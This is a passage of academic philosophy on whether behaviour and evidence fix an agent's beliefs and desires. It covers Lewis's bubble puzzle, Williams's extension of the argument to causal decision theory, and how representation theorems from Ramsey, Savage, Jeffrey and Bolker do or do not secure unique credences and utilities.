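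On a more generous view, he directly perceives the objects around him, and his actions include their distant effects. If he looks at the stars, the stars are part of his evidence. If he throws stones from a mountaintop and starts an avalanche that smashes some houses, smashing them is one of his actions. The bubble now covers vast distances, but an interpreter can still rearrange things beyond it. Williams says that everyone has their own version of the bubble puzzle.

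On the generous view, the interpreter starts with more information than Lewis allowed her. Lewis started her with only bodily movements and the stimulation of the senses. Williams lets her start with what Karl's perceptions and choices are about. She knows, for example, that he sees a cube three metres to his left, hears trumpets, and chooses to throw the cube at the trumpets rather than sit on it and put up with the noise. She has to work out only his beliefs and desires, but she still cannot tell whether he believes in the void.

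Williams argues that widening the range of possible actions would not eliminate the bubble, and this seems right. Karl can't normally choose whether a fly near Alpha Centauri lives or dies, but God could offer him the choice. If God could offer him a choice about any proposition, it may seem that every proposition would describe something he might do, and that no two worlds would be equivalent. But Karl would still have to tell God what he wanted. His direct action would be to speak or point, and the fly's death would be a further result. The same is true of someone who thinks he can kill the fly by wiggling his fingers. The point also applies to ordinary long-range choices. A person who donates to an overseas charity does so by signing or clicking something.

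Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, argues that the contents of perception can enable thought about things outside the bubble. Suppose Karl can perceive things up to 100 metres away. His perceptions represent some things as a metre apart, and he uses this concept of a metre in thought. He can then form the thought that there are objects 200 metres away, either by using a larger number or by chaining shorter distances. If perception fixes what "a metre apart" means, this thought is definitely about something outside the bubble. He could add detail to the thought with colours and other perceptible qualities.

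Chalmers was responding to a later book in which Williams explained the content of perception by its function. On that account, roughly, a perceptual state represents a situation if its function is to occur because of situations like that. In *Reply to Critics* (2021), Williams answers that such functions may not settle which spatial relation Karl perceives. Two things in Karl's bubble are a "metre*" apart exactly when they are a metre apart, but the metre* relation follows a different pattern elsewhere. Whenever two things a metre apart have produced the relevant state in Karl, they have also been a metre* apart. The bubble could be large enough to include everything his ancestors perceived, and then evolution would not have favoured one relation over the other.

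Williams says only that there is a fair chance this reply works, and a better theory of perceptual content might defeat it. But Chalmers's proposal also needs thoughts with parts, such as a concept of a metre that Karl can use in many different thoughts. Lewis's model assigns content to a whole system of beliefs and desires and leaves open whether the system has such parts. Chalmers is therefore suggesting an addition to the model, not identifying a mistake in the proof.

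### Evidence that falls short of certainty

Conditionalisation requires evidence to be certain, which seems to favour a small bubble. If Karl glimpses a dagger in a dim hallway, he may be very confident that it is there, but he is hardly certain. He might be certain only that something looks like a dagger to him. If all evidence had to be certain, his evidence would seem to concern only his own experience.

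Jeffrey's rule, which also handles letters read in bad light, avoids this conclusion. Experience assigns new credences to a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, and the rest of Karl's credences adjust to match:

new C(X) = Σ c(P) × C(X | P)

Here P ranges over the possibilities, and c(P) is the credence that experience gives to P. Suppose the glimpse gives Karl a credence of 0.9 that there is a dagger and 0.1 that there isn't. If he were certain there was a dagger, his credence in an intruder would be 0.8, and if he were certain there wasn't, it would be 0.2. His new credence in an intruder is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Ordinary conditionalisation is the special case where one possibility gets a credence of 1.

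Karl's evidence can now be about the dagger itself, so his bubble has to include the dagger. But beliefs about the void still survive. Suppose the ordinary Karl has a credence of 0.02 in the void and regards daggers as irrelevant to it. After the glimpse, his credence is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.02. The rival Karl starts at 0.98 and stays there for the same reason. Even when the evidence is relevant, the two assignments agree about every class of equivalent worlds, because the rule averages results on which they already agree, using the same weights for both.

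Williams sees a possible loophole in which friends' testimony directly sets someone's credence in a strange world. It would apply very widely, because friends can mention almost anything. If hearing a hypothesis were enough to make it part of one's evidence, the colour of unseen emeralds would count too, and hardly any worlds would be left to exchange. So the bubble puzzle requires some limit on what experience can change directly.

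One existing theory of such updates would close the loophole. Williams reports Schwarz's view that every Jeffrey update comes from ordinary conditionalisation on an exact pattern of sense-data. The propositions about these patterns are "virtual", meaning that they describe no real way for the world to be and serve only to track how experience changes a person's other credences. If this is right, an interpreter can run the original argument with virtual worlds that include patterns of sense-data. The bubble is then as small as it can be, and the rearranged credences still include a high credence in a real void, even though the evidence seemed to be about daggers.

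### Accepting or resisting the result

If only Karl's evidence, his behaviour and the demand for rational fit determined what he thinks, then by Lewis's rule for ties it would be indeterminate whether he believes in distant stars or in a region where everything is merely as if there were such stars. His beliefs about the early history of the universe would be indeterminate too.

This comes very close to what Williams calls representational scepticism, the view that people cannot form thoughts that are genuinely about the external world. Unlike someone who doubts that the external world exists, a representational sceptic may grant that there is sealing wax on an envelope. But the sceptic holds that people who seem to judge this are making a less demanding judgement, perhaps only that their experiences are of a sealing-waxy kind. The bubble argument doesn't quite prove representational scepticism,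 since some of the tied assignments do give Karl beliefs about the external world. It implies that there is no fact about whether he has them.

This is hard to accept, and neither Lewis nor Williams was tempted to. Anyone who accepted it would have to say that there is no fact about whether she herself believes in the void, however sincerely she denies it. Her words wouldn't settle the question, because on this approach their meanings depend on her beliefs.

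The Irish philosopher George Berkeley (1685–1753) offers a way to keep both the theory of content and our thoughts about ordinary objects. He held that an idea can represent only what it resembles, and that only another idea resembles an idea, so what we call external objects must themselves be ideas. Williams adapts this to the bubble puzzle. Suppose that Karl's evidence consists of sense-data, that his actions are strivings, and that possible worlds differ only in their patterns of sense-data and strivings. Each class then contains only one world, so an interpreter has no worlds to rearrange within a class. On this view, a star is made up of actual and possible experiences, and Karl's evidence and behaviour can determine that he is thinking about it.

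The reply is consistent, but it changes our account of the world to save a theory of the mind. It is also hard to combine with a large bubble. If Karl directly perceives rocks, the corresponding reply would be that worlds never differ in what is inside an unopened rock. Berkeley had an independent argument that only minds and ideas exist, but it is hard to see what independent argument could show that rocks exist and their unseen insides don't.

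Lewis kept the ordinary view of the world and concluded that a correct interpretation must meet conditions beyond fit, such as ascribing reasonable attitudes. Williams is inclined to agree. Stalnaker also thinks further constraints are necessary, but he would look for them in the causal relations between thinkers and their surroundings. Someone might instead stop trying to explain content by rationalising behaviour and start from something else.

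### Which differences are real

Any such constraint must exclude the void, but it need not distinguish between every pair of assignments. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the numbers but not the temperatures. Similarly, some differences between assignments that fit may be differences only in the numbers.

The difference between green and non-green emeralds isn't like this. Schwarz says a high credence in green emeralds is a genuinely different attitude from a high credence in blue ones, even if both lead to all the same choices. The attitudes also differ in whether they are correct. If someone opens the crate after Karl's death and finds green stones, the ordinary Karl was right about them and the swapped Karl was wrong.

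A case in Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) is much less clear. Stalnaker defined belief and desire together, in passages that Stanley quotes in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*. On his account, people who desire something are inclined to do whatever would help bring it about if their beliefs were true. People who believe something are inclined to do whatever would help get them what they want if that belief and their others were true. Stalnaker argued that these dispositions don't settle which individuals a person's attitudes are about. Suppose Karl opens the door because he believes that Alice is outside and wants to talk to her. If an interpreter replaced Alice with Bob in both the belief and the desire, those attitudes would still lead Karl to open the door.

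That example is too simple, because Alice and Bob look different and Karl would react differently to each. Schwarz therefore considers two worlds that differ only in that Alice and Bob have traded places. In the second world, Bob has Alice's face, memories, job and friends, and Alice has his. The person at Karl's door has the same appearance and history in both worlds, but is Alice in one and Bob in the other. Philosophers call this a haecceitistic difference, from a Latin word for "thisness".

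Suppose also that none of the actions open to Karl involves the identity of Alice or Bob. He can greet the person at the door, but greeting Alice in particular isn't a separate option. The two worlds are then equivalent, and an interpreter can swap their credences and desirabilities as she did with the emeralds.

Schwarz denies that this is a problem, because he thinks there is a useful notion of belief and desire on which nobody's attitudes distinguish between two such worlds. He recommends leaving haecceitistic differences out of the worlds to which C and V assign numbers. A theorist who includes them anyway should expect that Karl's behaviour won't determine how C and V treat them, and needn't worry about it.

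One objection is that people care about particular individuals. If Karl loves Alice, he doesn't want a replacement, however similar. But if Alice were replaced, Karl would have spent years with one person and now be facing another, which is a difference in history that can be described without using any names. In the traded world, the person at the door is the one Karl met years ago and has lived with ever since, so he seems to have whatever he wanted when he wanted no replacement.

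Stalnaker held instead, as Stanley explains, that beliefs have definite contents because of their causal connections with the world, and that the meaning of a name is the thing it names. On this view Karl's belief is about Alice because she, and not Bob, has affected him. This is compatible with what Schwarz says if he and Stalnaker mean different things by "content". Lewis's narrow content doesn't depend on which city Pierre's word "Londres" names, and in the same way it need not depend on which individual is at the door. A theory of what everyday belief reports mean probably has to take such facts into account.

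Schwarz treats differences between properties similarly. Two fundamental properties might trade roles between one world and another, so that each does in the second world what the other did in the first. Every object would move and look the same in both worlds. If Karl's attitudes don't distinguish between these worlds, an interpreter can move credence from one to the other without changing his beliefs.

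A similar choice of worlds would not make belief in the void harmless. A world with a void beyond Karl's bubble has no distant galaxies, and we can describe that difference without naming any individual or specifying which property plays which role. A theorist whose worlds ignored the difference would omit something that Karl, on any ordinary view of him, has an opinion about.

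## Whether the argument survives causal decision theory

Lewis's proof ranks acts by the evidential rule, which Lewis rejected. In *Causal decision theory* (1981), he argued that the rule goes wrong in Newcomb's problem. Suppose Karl can take both an open box containing £1,000 and a closed box, or only the closed box. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already guessed which he will choose. She put £1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected him to take only that box, and nothing if she expected him to take both.

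The evidential value of taking only the closed box is 0.99 × £1,000,000 = £990,000, and that of taking both is 0.01 × £1,000,000 + £1,000 = £11,000. But the million is already in the closed box or it isn't, and Karl can't change that. Either way, he ends up £1,000 richer if he takes both, and Lewis thought he should take both.

Williams points out that Lewis's proof would be fallacious under causal decision theory, which Lewis accepted. Lewis may have seen the gap, since his list of omissions in *New Work* includes "the causal aspect of rationalised behaviour". But that phrase may mean only that beliefs and desires cause what people do.

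### The causal formula

Causal decision theory starts by dividing the possible worlds into background hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes how the things Karl cares about depend on what he does now, and Karl has no influence over which hypothesis is true. In Newcomb's problem there are two: that the closed box contains the million and that it is empty. The value of a behaviour B is then

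causal value of B = Σ C(H) × (value of B within H)

where H ranges over the hypotheses, and

value of B within H = Σ C(w | B and H) × V(w)

The second line is the evidential formula, applied only to the worlds in H. The causal rule differs in weighting each hypothesis by C(H), Karl's credence in it before he supposes anything about what he will do, while the evidential rule in effect uses C(H | B). If Karl has a credence of 0.5 that the million is there, taking only the closed box has a causal value of 500,000 and taking both has a causal value of 501,000. The causal value of taking both is 1,000 higher whatever his credence.

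In most everyday choices, people don't treat what they do as evidence about the background. C(H | B) then equals C(H), and each act has the same value under both rules.

### Why swapping single worlds can fail

Lewis's proof allows an interpreter to swap any two worlds in which Karl has the same evidence and behaves the same way. Under the causal rule, such a swap can change the weights of the hypotheses, and those weights affect the value of every act. Schwarz noticed this problem in the emerald case, where Karl's credence that he digs and the stones are green now affects the value of his other options as well as that of digging.

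Williams shows what can go wrong with an example about a tax. Suppose Karl is deciding whether to announce a progressive tax. On one background hypothesis the world is uniform, so that it is much the same outside his bubble as inside it. On the other there is hellfire everywhere outside. The table shows a reasonable assignment and the result of swapping the two worlds where he announces the tax. (Williams's accepted manuscript prints 0.48 as the credence in each uniform world, but its sums need 0.49.)

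| World | Credence | Desirability | Credence after the swap | Desirability after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellfire outside, announce | 0.01 | −100 | 0.49 | 10 |
| Hellfire outside, don't announce | 0.01 | −100 | 0.01 | −100 |
| Uniform, announce | 0.49 | 10 | 0.01 | −100 |
| Uniform, don't announce | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |

Before the swap, Karl's credence in hellfire is 0.02, so announcing the tax has a causal value of 0.02 × −100 + 0.98 × 10 = 7.8. After the swap, his credence in hellfire is 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.5, so announcing the tax has a causal value of 0.5 × −100 + 0.5 × 10 = −45. Its evidential value is 7.8 both before and after the swap.

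The two rules disagree after the swap because Karl now treats his own announcement as evidence about hellfire. His credence in hellfire is 0.98 if he supposes that he will announce the tax and 0.02 if he supposes that he won't. The causal rule gives this connection no weight because announcing the tax neither causes nor prevents hellfire.

Williams's example shows that the swap changes the acts' causal values, but not yet that the swapped assignment fails to fit. Fit depends on which act ranks highest, and announcing ranks highest both before and after the swap. Before the swap, announcing has a causal value of 7.8 and not announcing has a causal value of −2. After it, announcing has a value of −45 and not announcing has a value of 0.5 × −100 + 0.5 × 0 = −50.

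The choice also flips if the world with hellfire outside and no announcement has a desirability of 0 instead of −100. Not announcing then has a causal value of 0 both before and after the swap, while the value of announcing still drops from 7.8 to −45. The original Karl announces the tax and the swapped Karl doesn't, so the two assignments no longer fit the same behaviour.

### Exchanging whole hypotheses

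Williams repairs the argument by exchanging whole hypotheses instead of single worlds. In the tax example, the interpreter also swaps the two worlds where Karl doesn't announce the tax. With Williams's original desirabilities, this gives:

| World | Credence | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Hellfire outside, announce | 0.49 | 10 |
| Hellfire outside, don't announce | 0.49 | 0 |
| Uniform, announce | 0.01 | −100 |
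| Uniform, don't announce | 0.01 | −100 |

Announcing the tax again has a causal value of 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × −100 = 7.8, and not announcing it again has a value of −2. Karl is now 98 per cent sure that hellfire rages outside his bubble, but he is content with that and dreads the ordinary world. If the world with hellfire and no announcement originally had a desirability of 0, the exchange still restores the original values, which are then 7.8 and 0.

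The general method uses the classes of equivalent worlds from Lewis's proof. These classes divide each hypothesis into cells of worlds that agree on Karl's evidence and behaviour. To exchange two hypotheses, an interpreter swaps the total credence and average desirability of each cell in one with those of the matching cell in the other. This swaps the weights of the two hypotheses and the values each act has within them. The causal formula therefore sums the same products in a different order, and every act keeps its causal value.

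As in Lewis's proof, this still holds after new evidence, because the evidence eliminates matching cells from both hypotheses. Williams notes that a similar result holds for Jeffrey's rule.

The emerald swap was already an exchange of this kind, because it swapped the two worlds where Karl digs with each other, and did the same with the two where he doesn't. Karl can't affect the colour of the stones, so the background hypotheses are that they are green and that they are not. On these hypotheses, digging has a causal value of 9 both before and after the swap.

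When the geologist's letter reports other colours next door, the original Karl stays indoors. If the interpreter swaps only the digging worlds, however, Karl's credence in green after this letter is 0.5, and digging has a causal value of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5, against 2 for not digging. This assignment therefore wrongly predicts that he will dig.

An exchange only moves existing weights around, but the causal rule also permits more extreme rival assignments. In the tax example, an interpreter can assign Karl no credence in the uniform world, 0.5 in the world with hellfire and an announcement (desirability 7.8), and 0.5 in the world with hellfire and no announcement (desirability −2). Both acts keep their causal values, but Karl is now certain of hellfire. This works because his act isn't evidence about the background under either the old or the new assignment, so causal and evidential values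 coincide under both and Lewis's original proof applies. Williams's exchange is more general because it also covers people who treat their acts as such evidence, as Karl does in Newcomb's problem.

### Which hypotheses can trade places

Williams assumes for simplicity that every background hypothesis overlaps every class of equivalent worlds, which means each hypothesis is compatible with everything Karl might experience and do. He adds that an interpreter needs only two such hypotheses, because she can swap those and leave the others unchanged.

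Lewis's own hypotheses are too detailed to meet this condition. According to the definition quoted in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, each one specifies as fully as possible how the things the agent cares about depend on her present acts. If Karl cares about getting the banknotes, one hypothesis will be that hitting the seesaw brings them to him. That hypothesis contains no world where he hits the seesaw and gets nothing.

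Fortunately for the argument, an interpreter can swap two hypotheses as long as they overlap the same classes, even if some classes overlap neither. She can swap "hitting the seesaw brings the notes, and the world is uniform" with "hitting the seesaw brings the notes, and there is hellfire outside". She can't swap the hypothesis that umbrellas keep Karl dry with the hypothesis that they funnel water down his neck, because a world where he opens his umbrella in the rain and stays dry belongs to the first hypothesis and has no counterpart in the second.

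The hellfire, like the void, has to begin wherever Karl's life stops, or he could drive out and find it missing. The hypothesis therefore has a strange causal implication: a distant town is intact if Karl visits and in flames if he stays at home, so anyone who believes the hypothesis thinks Karl could save the town by going there. The evidential version of the argument only required his trip to be evidence that the town was intact. An interpreter who finds the causal implication too strange can still use the emeralds, whose colour doesn't depend on where Karl goes.

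An exchange may be available even when Karl can affect something he never observes. Suppose he can press a button that dyes the stones at the gem cutter's workshop, and he never learns the result. The original Karl wants the stones to be green and believes the button turns them green. The rival Karl wants them to be some other colour and believes the button turns them that colour. Both press the button, even though the exchange has reversed Karl's belief about what pressing it causes.

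Lewis's definition mentions what the agent cares about, which suggests another objection. The rival Karl has different desires, so he might need different background hypotheses, and the exchange would then have compared the two assignments by the wrong formula. But because the exchange moves desirabilities from cell to cell, if the original Karl is indifferent among the worlds within each cell, an interpreter can make the rival Karl indifferent among them too. The same hypotheses then cover everything that matters to either of them.

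### Bets on the background

Discussing the emeralds, Schwarz says he isn't sure how far causal decision theory reduces the indeterminacy. He guesses that Lewis's argument can be adjusted, and says it would be odd if beliefs and desires were radically indeterminate on the evidential theory but fully determinate on the causal one. Williams's exchange, published four years later, supports the guess. Schwarz's main worry, however, is about what counts as an act. If Karl could bet on the colour of the unseen stones, his bets might reveal what he believes about them.

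An ordinary bet doesn't prevent the interpreter from exchanging hypotheses about the colour of the stones. Suppose a bookmaker offers to pay Karl £100 if the stones are green, and Karl accepts. On the reasonable assignment, he is confident that the stones are green and that the bookmaker will therefore pay. On a rival assignment, he is confident that the stones are not green and that the bookmaker will pay anyway by mistake. Karl expects to receive £100 on both assignments, so both explain why he accepts the bet.

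The exchange fails for the gambles that Schwarz considers, which by definition lead to the good outcome only if the stones are green. This rules out a muddled bookmaker. Schwarz calls this conception of acts unrealistic, but he suspects that causal decision theory would need few further constraints for us to infer beliefs about unseen emeralds from bets. He asks what would follow if the desirability of a state of affairs were generally independent of the choices that led to it, but leaves the question open. Such a constraint would go beyond fit, because it restricts what Karl may want.

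### Savage-style theories

Elliott thinks Lewis's conclusion holds under a wide range of decision theories. He cites Williams's result for causal decision theory and his own similar argument about theories in the style of the statistician Leonard Savage. In these theories, an act is a function that assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and preferences between acts determine the agent's credences in the states.

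*Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction* (Elliott 2017) shows that these credences don't cover everything a person has opinions about. Savage's method assigns a credence to a proposition only if it is equivalent to some set of states. If a state leaves open whether Karl announces the tax, no set of states is equivalent to his announcing it, so his preferences don't fix how likely he thinks he is to announce it. The same is true of many outcomes. Elliott is confident that he will eat dinner tomorrow, but whether he does depends partly on what he chooses, so no set of states is equivalent to that proposition either.

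The tax example shows how much freedom this leaves. On the original assignment, Karl has a credence of 0.5 that he will announce the tax. An interpreter can raise it to 0.9 by changing the four credences in the table to 0.018, 0.002, 0.882 and 0.098, in that order. His credence in hellfire is still 0.02, and the causal values are still 7.8 for announcing and −2 for not announcing.

Elliott's argument needs only one of two weak conditions: that some state leaves open whether the agent performs a certain act, or that some state leaves open whether a certain outcome occurs. It is hard to see how a useful theory of choice could avoid them. If every state settled what the agent did, comparing acts within a state would be pointless, and if every act had the same outcome in a given state, no act could do better there than another. The argument therefore also applies to many theories that drop Savage's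 more controversial assumptions, including that states are independent of acts.

Some philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn, hold that people have no credences about acts under their control, which would leave no such credences for preferences to fix. Elliott objects that he can be confident today that he will choose a caffeinated drink tomorrow, and confident afterwards that he did. On Spohn's view, this credence would have to vanish at the moment of choice and then come back, which conditionalisation doesn't allow. This seems a good reason to think that people do have credences about such acts.

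Elliott's result is less disturbing than Williams's. Williams's exchange changes Karl's credences in the background hypotheses, whereas Elliott leaves Karl's credences in the states as they were and shows that his preferences don't settle his credences about his own acts and their outcomes. So if hellfire and uniformity are the states in a Savage-style theory, Elliott's argument gives no reason to doubt that Karl's credence in hellfire is 0.02.

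## When preferences fix credences and utilities, and when they do not

Lewis's conclusion seems to conflict with some of the best-known theorems in decision theory. Frank Ramsey, in an essay written in 1926, and Leonard Savage, in a 1954 book, each listed conditions, or axioms, that a person's preferences might satisfy. One axiom, transitivity, requires that anyone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. Ramsey and Savage proved that if someone's preferences satisfy all the axioms, only one probability function can combine with a utility function to yield those preferences. The utility function is also unique, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Decision theorists call such results representation theorems, and Elliott notes that a 1981 survey already covered 28 of them.

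If Karl's preferences satisfy the axioms, an interpreter who knows those preferences can apparently work out what he believes and wants. She could then reject the assignment on which he expects the buried emeralds not to be green. Probably no one's behaviour reveals so many preferences, but we can suppose for now that the interpreter knows them all.

### Measuring credence with bets

Savage's acts link each state of the world to a consequence, which is a way things might turn out for Karl. For example, a bet on rain links rain to winning £10 and dry weather to winning nothing. The value of an act f is its expected utility:

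value of f = Σ p(s) × u(f(s))

Here s ranges over the states, p(s) is Karl's credence in s, and u(f(s)) is the utility of what he gets in s.

Schwarz describes how preferences between bets reveal what someone believes. Suppose Karl would rather win £10 than nothing, and we assign these outcomes utilities of 10 and 0. A bet that pays £10 if it rains then has an expected utility of 10 times his credence in rain, and the same bet on dry weather has 10 times his credence in dry weather. If he prefers the bet on dry weather, he must think dry weather more likely. The same goes for any other prize he wants.

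A lottery can turn this comparison into a number. Suppose there are 100 tickets and Karl doesn't care which one he holds, so his credence that any given ticket will win is 0.01. If he prefers a bet on rain to 29 tickets for the same prize, but prefers 31 tickets to the bet, his credence in rain is between 0.29 and 0.31. A lottery with more tickets would narrow the range. Savage's axioms ensure that the states divide finely enough for this, which is why his theorem needs infinitely many states.

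The interpreter can measure utilities in a similar way. Let being dry without an umbrella have a utility of 10, and being wet without one a utility of 0. Suppose Karl is indifferent between being dry with an umbrella and holding 80 of the 100 tickets in a lottery that leaves him dry without an umbrella if he wins and wet without one if he loses. Being dry with an umbrella then has a utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

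Ramsey measured utilities first. He started with a proposition that the person, say Karl, doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads. If Karl is indifferent between winning on heads and winning on tails, his credence in heads is 0.5, and we can use gambles on the coin to compare differences in utility. These utilities then fix his other credences. For example, if a consequence with a utility of 3 is exactly as good as a bet on rain that yields 10 or 0, his credence in rain is 0.3. Bradley (2004) argues in *Ramsey's representation theorem* that we should understand the theorem as a solution to the problem of measuring partial belief, and that in many ways nobody has improved on it.

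Bets could also reveal what Karl thinks about the emeralds, provided that they pay according to the stones' actual colour and not a bookmaker's opinion of it. The original Karl would rather bet on green and the swapped Karl on some other colour, so their preferences differ even though they behave alike on the same evidence. Savage's theorem doesn't contradict Lewis's proof, because the theorem starts from preferences about all such bets and the proof starts from behaviour. But an interpreter who knew all of Karl's preferences would still face other rival interpretations, which agree about every preference.

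### Trading credence against desirability

In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, Karl has preferences between propositions. He prefers one to another if he would rather the first were true, so he doesn't need preferences about artificial bets. The desirability of a proposition X, written V(X), is an average over the worlds in X, as in the evidential rule that Lewis used in his proof.

Schwarz reports that the mathematicians Ethan Bolker and Kurt Gödel found a way to change both credences and desirabilities in this theory without changing any preference. Set the zero of the scale so that the set of all worlds has a desirability of 0. Then, for a suitable number k, let

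C′(X) = C(X) × (1 + kV(X))

V′(X) = V(X) × (1 + k) / (1 + kV(X))

The number k is suitable if 1 + k is positive and 1 + kV(X) is positive for every proposition X.

Suppose Karl has a credence of 0.5 in dry weather, with a desirability of 1, and a credence of 0.5 in rain, with a desirability of −1. If k is 0.5, his new credence in dry weather is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and his new credence in rain is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Dry weather still has a desirability of 1, but rain now has a desirability of −1 × 1.5 / 0.5 = −3. Other values of k give other rivals:

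| k | Credence in dry weather | Desirability of dry weather | Credence in rain | Desirability of rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | −3 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | −19 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.33 |

One Karl thinks rain is as likely as not and mildly dislikes it. Another is almost sure it will stay dry but would hate rain.

The ranking stays the same when propositions overlap. Suppose someone will also toss a fair coin, and Karl doesn't care how it lands. On the original assignment, "dry or heads" has a desirability of 1/3, "heads" 0, and "rain or heads" −1/3. When k is 0.5, these become 0.43, 0 and −0.6. On both assignments, Karl's ranking from best to worst is "dry", "dry or heads", "heads", "rain or heads", "rain".

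The method works because C′(X) × V′(X) always equals (1 + k) × C(X) × V(X), so the product of a proposition's credence and desirability changes only in its unit. As Schwarz puts it, Karl's preferences can at most determine these products, not how much credence and desirability each contribute.

These rival interpretations are less extreme than Lewis's. If Karl gives a proposition no credence, he still gives it none after the transformation. If he finds two propositions equally desirable and one twice as likely as the other, it remains twice as likely. So an interpreter can't use this method to make him certain of the void if he wasn't before. She also can't use it to produce the emerald swap, because Karl would rather it were true that he digs and the stones are green than that he digs and they are some other colour, and the swap reverses that preference. This supports Schwarz's suspicion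 that Lewis had a different kind of indeterminacy in mind.

#### Restoring uniqueness

The range of possible values for k depends on how good and how bad things could be for Karl. In the weather example, desirabilities range from −1 to 1, so k can be any number between −1 and 1, and his credence in dry weather can be any number between 0 and 1. If there is no limit to how bad things could be, any positive k makes 1 + kV(X) negative for some bad enough proposition. If there is no limit to how good things could be, any negative k does the same for some good enough proposition. If desirability has no limit in either direction, k must be 0, and Karl's preferences fix his credences.

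This is an odd way to make Karl's credences determinate, because his opinion about the weather doesn't seem to depend on how good or bad he thinks things can get. It implies that there is a fact about how likely he thinks rain is if he ranks ever better heavens and ever worse hells without limit, but that there may not be one if he thinks there is a limit to how good a life can be.

The philosopher James Joyce instead took comparative beliefs as given alongside preferences. Suppose the interpreter knows that Karl thinks rain exactly as likely as heads. Every k other than 0 changes his credence in rain but leaves his credence in heads at 0.5, so only the original assignment fits. In general, a sufficiently rich ranking of propositions by likelihood fixes a single probability function, and preferences then fix the desirabilities up to the choice of zero and unit. Joyce thus gets uniqueness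 without assuming unlimited desires. But Lewis's all-knowing observer couldn't simply take Karl's comparative beliefs as given, because they are part of what she is trying to work out.

*The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997) treats the lack of uniqueness in Jeffrey's theory as a formal version of the problem of inferring beliefs and desires from behaviour. Its solution is to extend Karl's preferences to conditionals. For example, he might prefer that it be true that if it rains he gets £10 than that if it stays dry he gets £10. Such preferences play much the same role as preferences between bets in Savage's theory. If his ranking of conditionals is rational and rich enough, it fixes a single probability function, and a desirability function up to a choice of scale.

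The proof relies on Adams's thesis, according to which Karl's credence in "if it rains, I'll get £10" equals his credence in getting £10 conditional on rain. Earlier results showed that no single proposition could always have that probability, so in the dissertation a conditional can express different propositions in different contexts. The interpreter therefore needs a substantial theory of what conditionals mean, as well as further preferences, to get uniqueness.

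### Prizes that are worth more in some states

A more serious problem arises if the value of a prize depends on the state in which Karl receives it. Suppose he is indifferent about whether to pay £100 for a policy that would pay him £400 after a flood. The policy would leave him £300 better off if there were a flood and £100 worse off if there weren't. If money is worth the same to him either way, his credence in a flood must be 0.25, since 0.25 × 300 = 0.75 × 100. But perhaps each pound would matter three times as much to him if his kitchen were under water. The same indifference would then imply a credence of only 0.1, since 0.1 × 3 × 300 = 0.9 × 100.

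Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane discussed this problem in 1990, and the economist Edi Karni discussed it in 1993. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* gives a general recipe for such rivals. Start with credences p and utilities u. Choose any other probability function c that gives some credence to every state that p does, and none to the rest. Then let the utility of a consequence x in state s be

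v(x, s) = (p(s) / c(s)) × u(x)

Multiplying c(s) by v(x, s) gives p(s) × u(x), so every state contributes the same amount to the value of each act as before.

For example, suppose an interpreter changes Karl's credences from 0.5 in rain and 0.5 in dry weather to 0.8 and 0.2. To compensate, she has to multiply every utility in rain by 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and every utility in dry weather by 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. An act with a utility of 8 in rain and 4 in dry weather originally has a value of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6. Its new utilities are 5 and 10, so its value is still 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6. The value of every other act also stays the same, so Karl's preferences between acts do not change.

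With this method, an interpreter can change Karl's expectations about his own experience, which she could not do with Lewis's exchange. Karl will notice if it rains, so worlds where it rains are not equivalent to worlds where it stays dry. But both assignments rationalise the same acts, provided that he doesn't treat his acts as evidence about the weather. Once the rain starts, the rival assignment gives everything 0.625 times its original utility, which doesn't change what Karl most wants to do.

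Partial evidence doesn't distinguish the assignments either. Suppose that clouds are four times as likely before rain as before dry weather. After seeing clouds, the original Karl has a credence of 0.8 in rain, and the rival Karl has a credence of about 0.94. An act with original utilities of 8 in rain and 4 in dry weather now has an expected utility of 7.2 on the original assignment and about 5.3 on the rival one. For an act with original utilities of 4 and 10, the expected utilities are 5.2 and about 3.8. Both Karls prefer the first act. After conditionalisation, every act's expected utility on the rival assignment is about 0.74 times its expected utility on the original, so the two assignments rank all acts the same way.

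The multipliers are positive, so the interpreter still can't use them to reverse Karl's preference between two consequences in a given state, such as by making him want to get soaked. But she can change a credence of 0.9 in rain to 0.1, or to anything else strictly between 0 and 1.

#### Why the axioms don't exclude these rivals

This is compatible with Savage's theorem, which gives Karl a unique probability function only among assignments where each consequence has the same utility in every state. One of Savage's axioms excludes some preferences that depend on the state. Roughly, if Karl prefers one consequence to another, he must also prefer getting it in any particular state, if the rest of the act stays the same. A man who prefers an umbrella to sunglasses in rain and sunglasses to an umbrella in dry weather would violate the axiom if "an umbrella" and "sunglasses" were the consequences.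 The rival assignments in the weather example rank the consequences in the same order in every state, so the axiom does not exclude them.

An interpreter who insists on constant utilities still has to decide what counts as constant. Suppose a pound will be worth either two dollars or one dollar tomorrow, and Karl values money in proportion to its amount. He is indifferent between receiving £100 if the pound is worth two dollars and receiving £100 if it is worth one. If a pound has the same value to him in both states, he thinks the two exchange rates equally likely. But the same acts, described in dollars, are receiving $200 in the first state and receiving $100 in the second. If a dollar has the same value to him in both states, he must think the second exchange rate twice as likely as the first, so his credences are 1/3 and 2/3. Savage's theorem gives a unique answer for each currency,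 but the two answers differ.

To choose between them, the interpreter would have to know how much Karl wants pounds and dollars at each exchange rate, which is a fact about his desires. She could try describing each consequence so fully that its value couldn't vary between states, such as "receiving £400 with the kitchen under water". But Savage's theory would then require acts that leave the kitchen under water in states without a flood.

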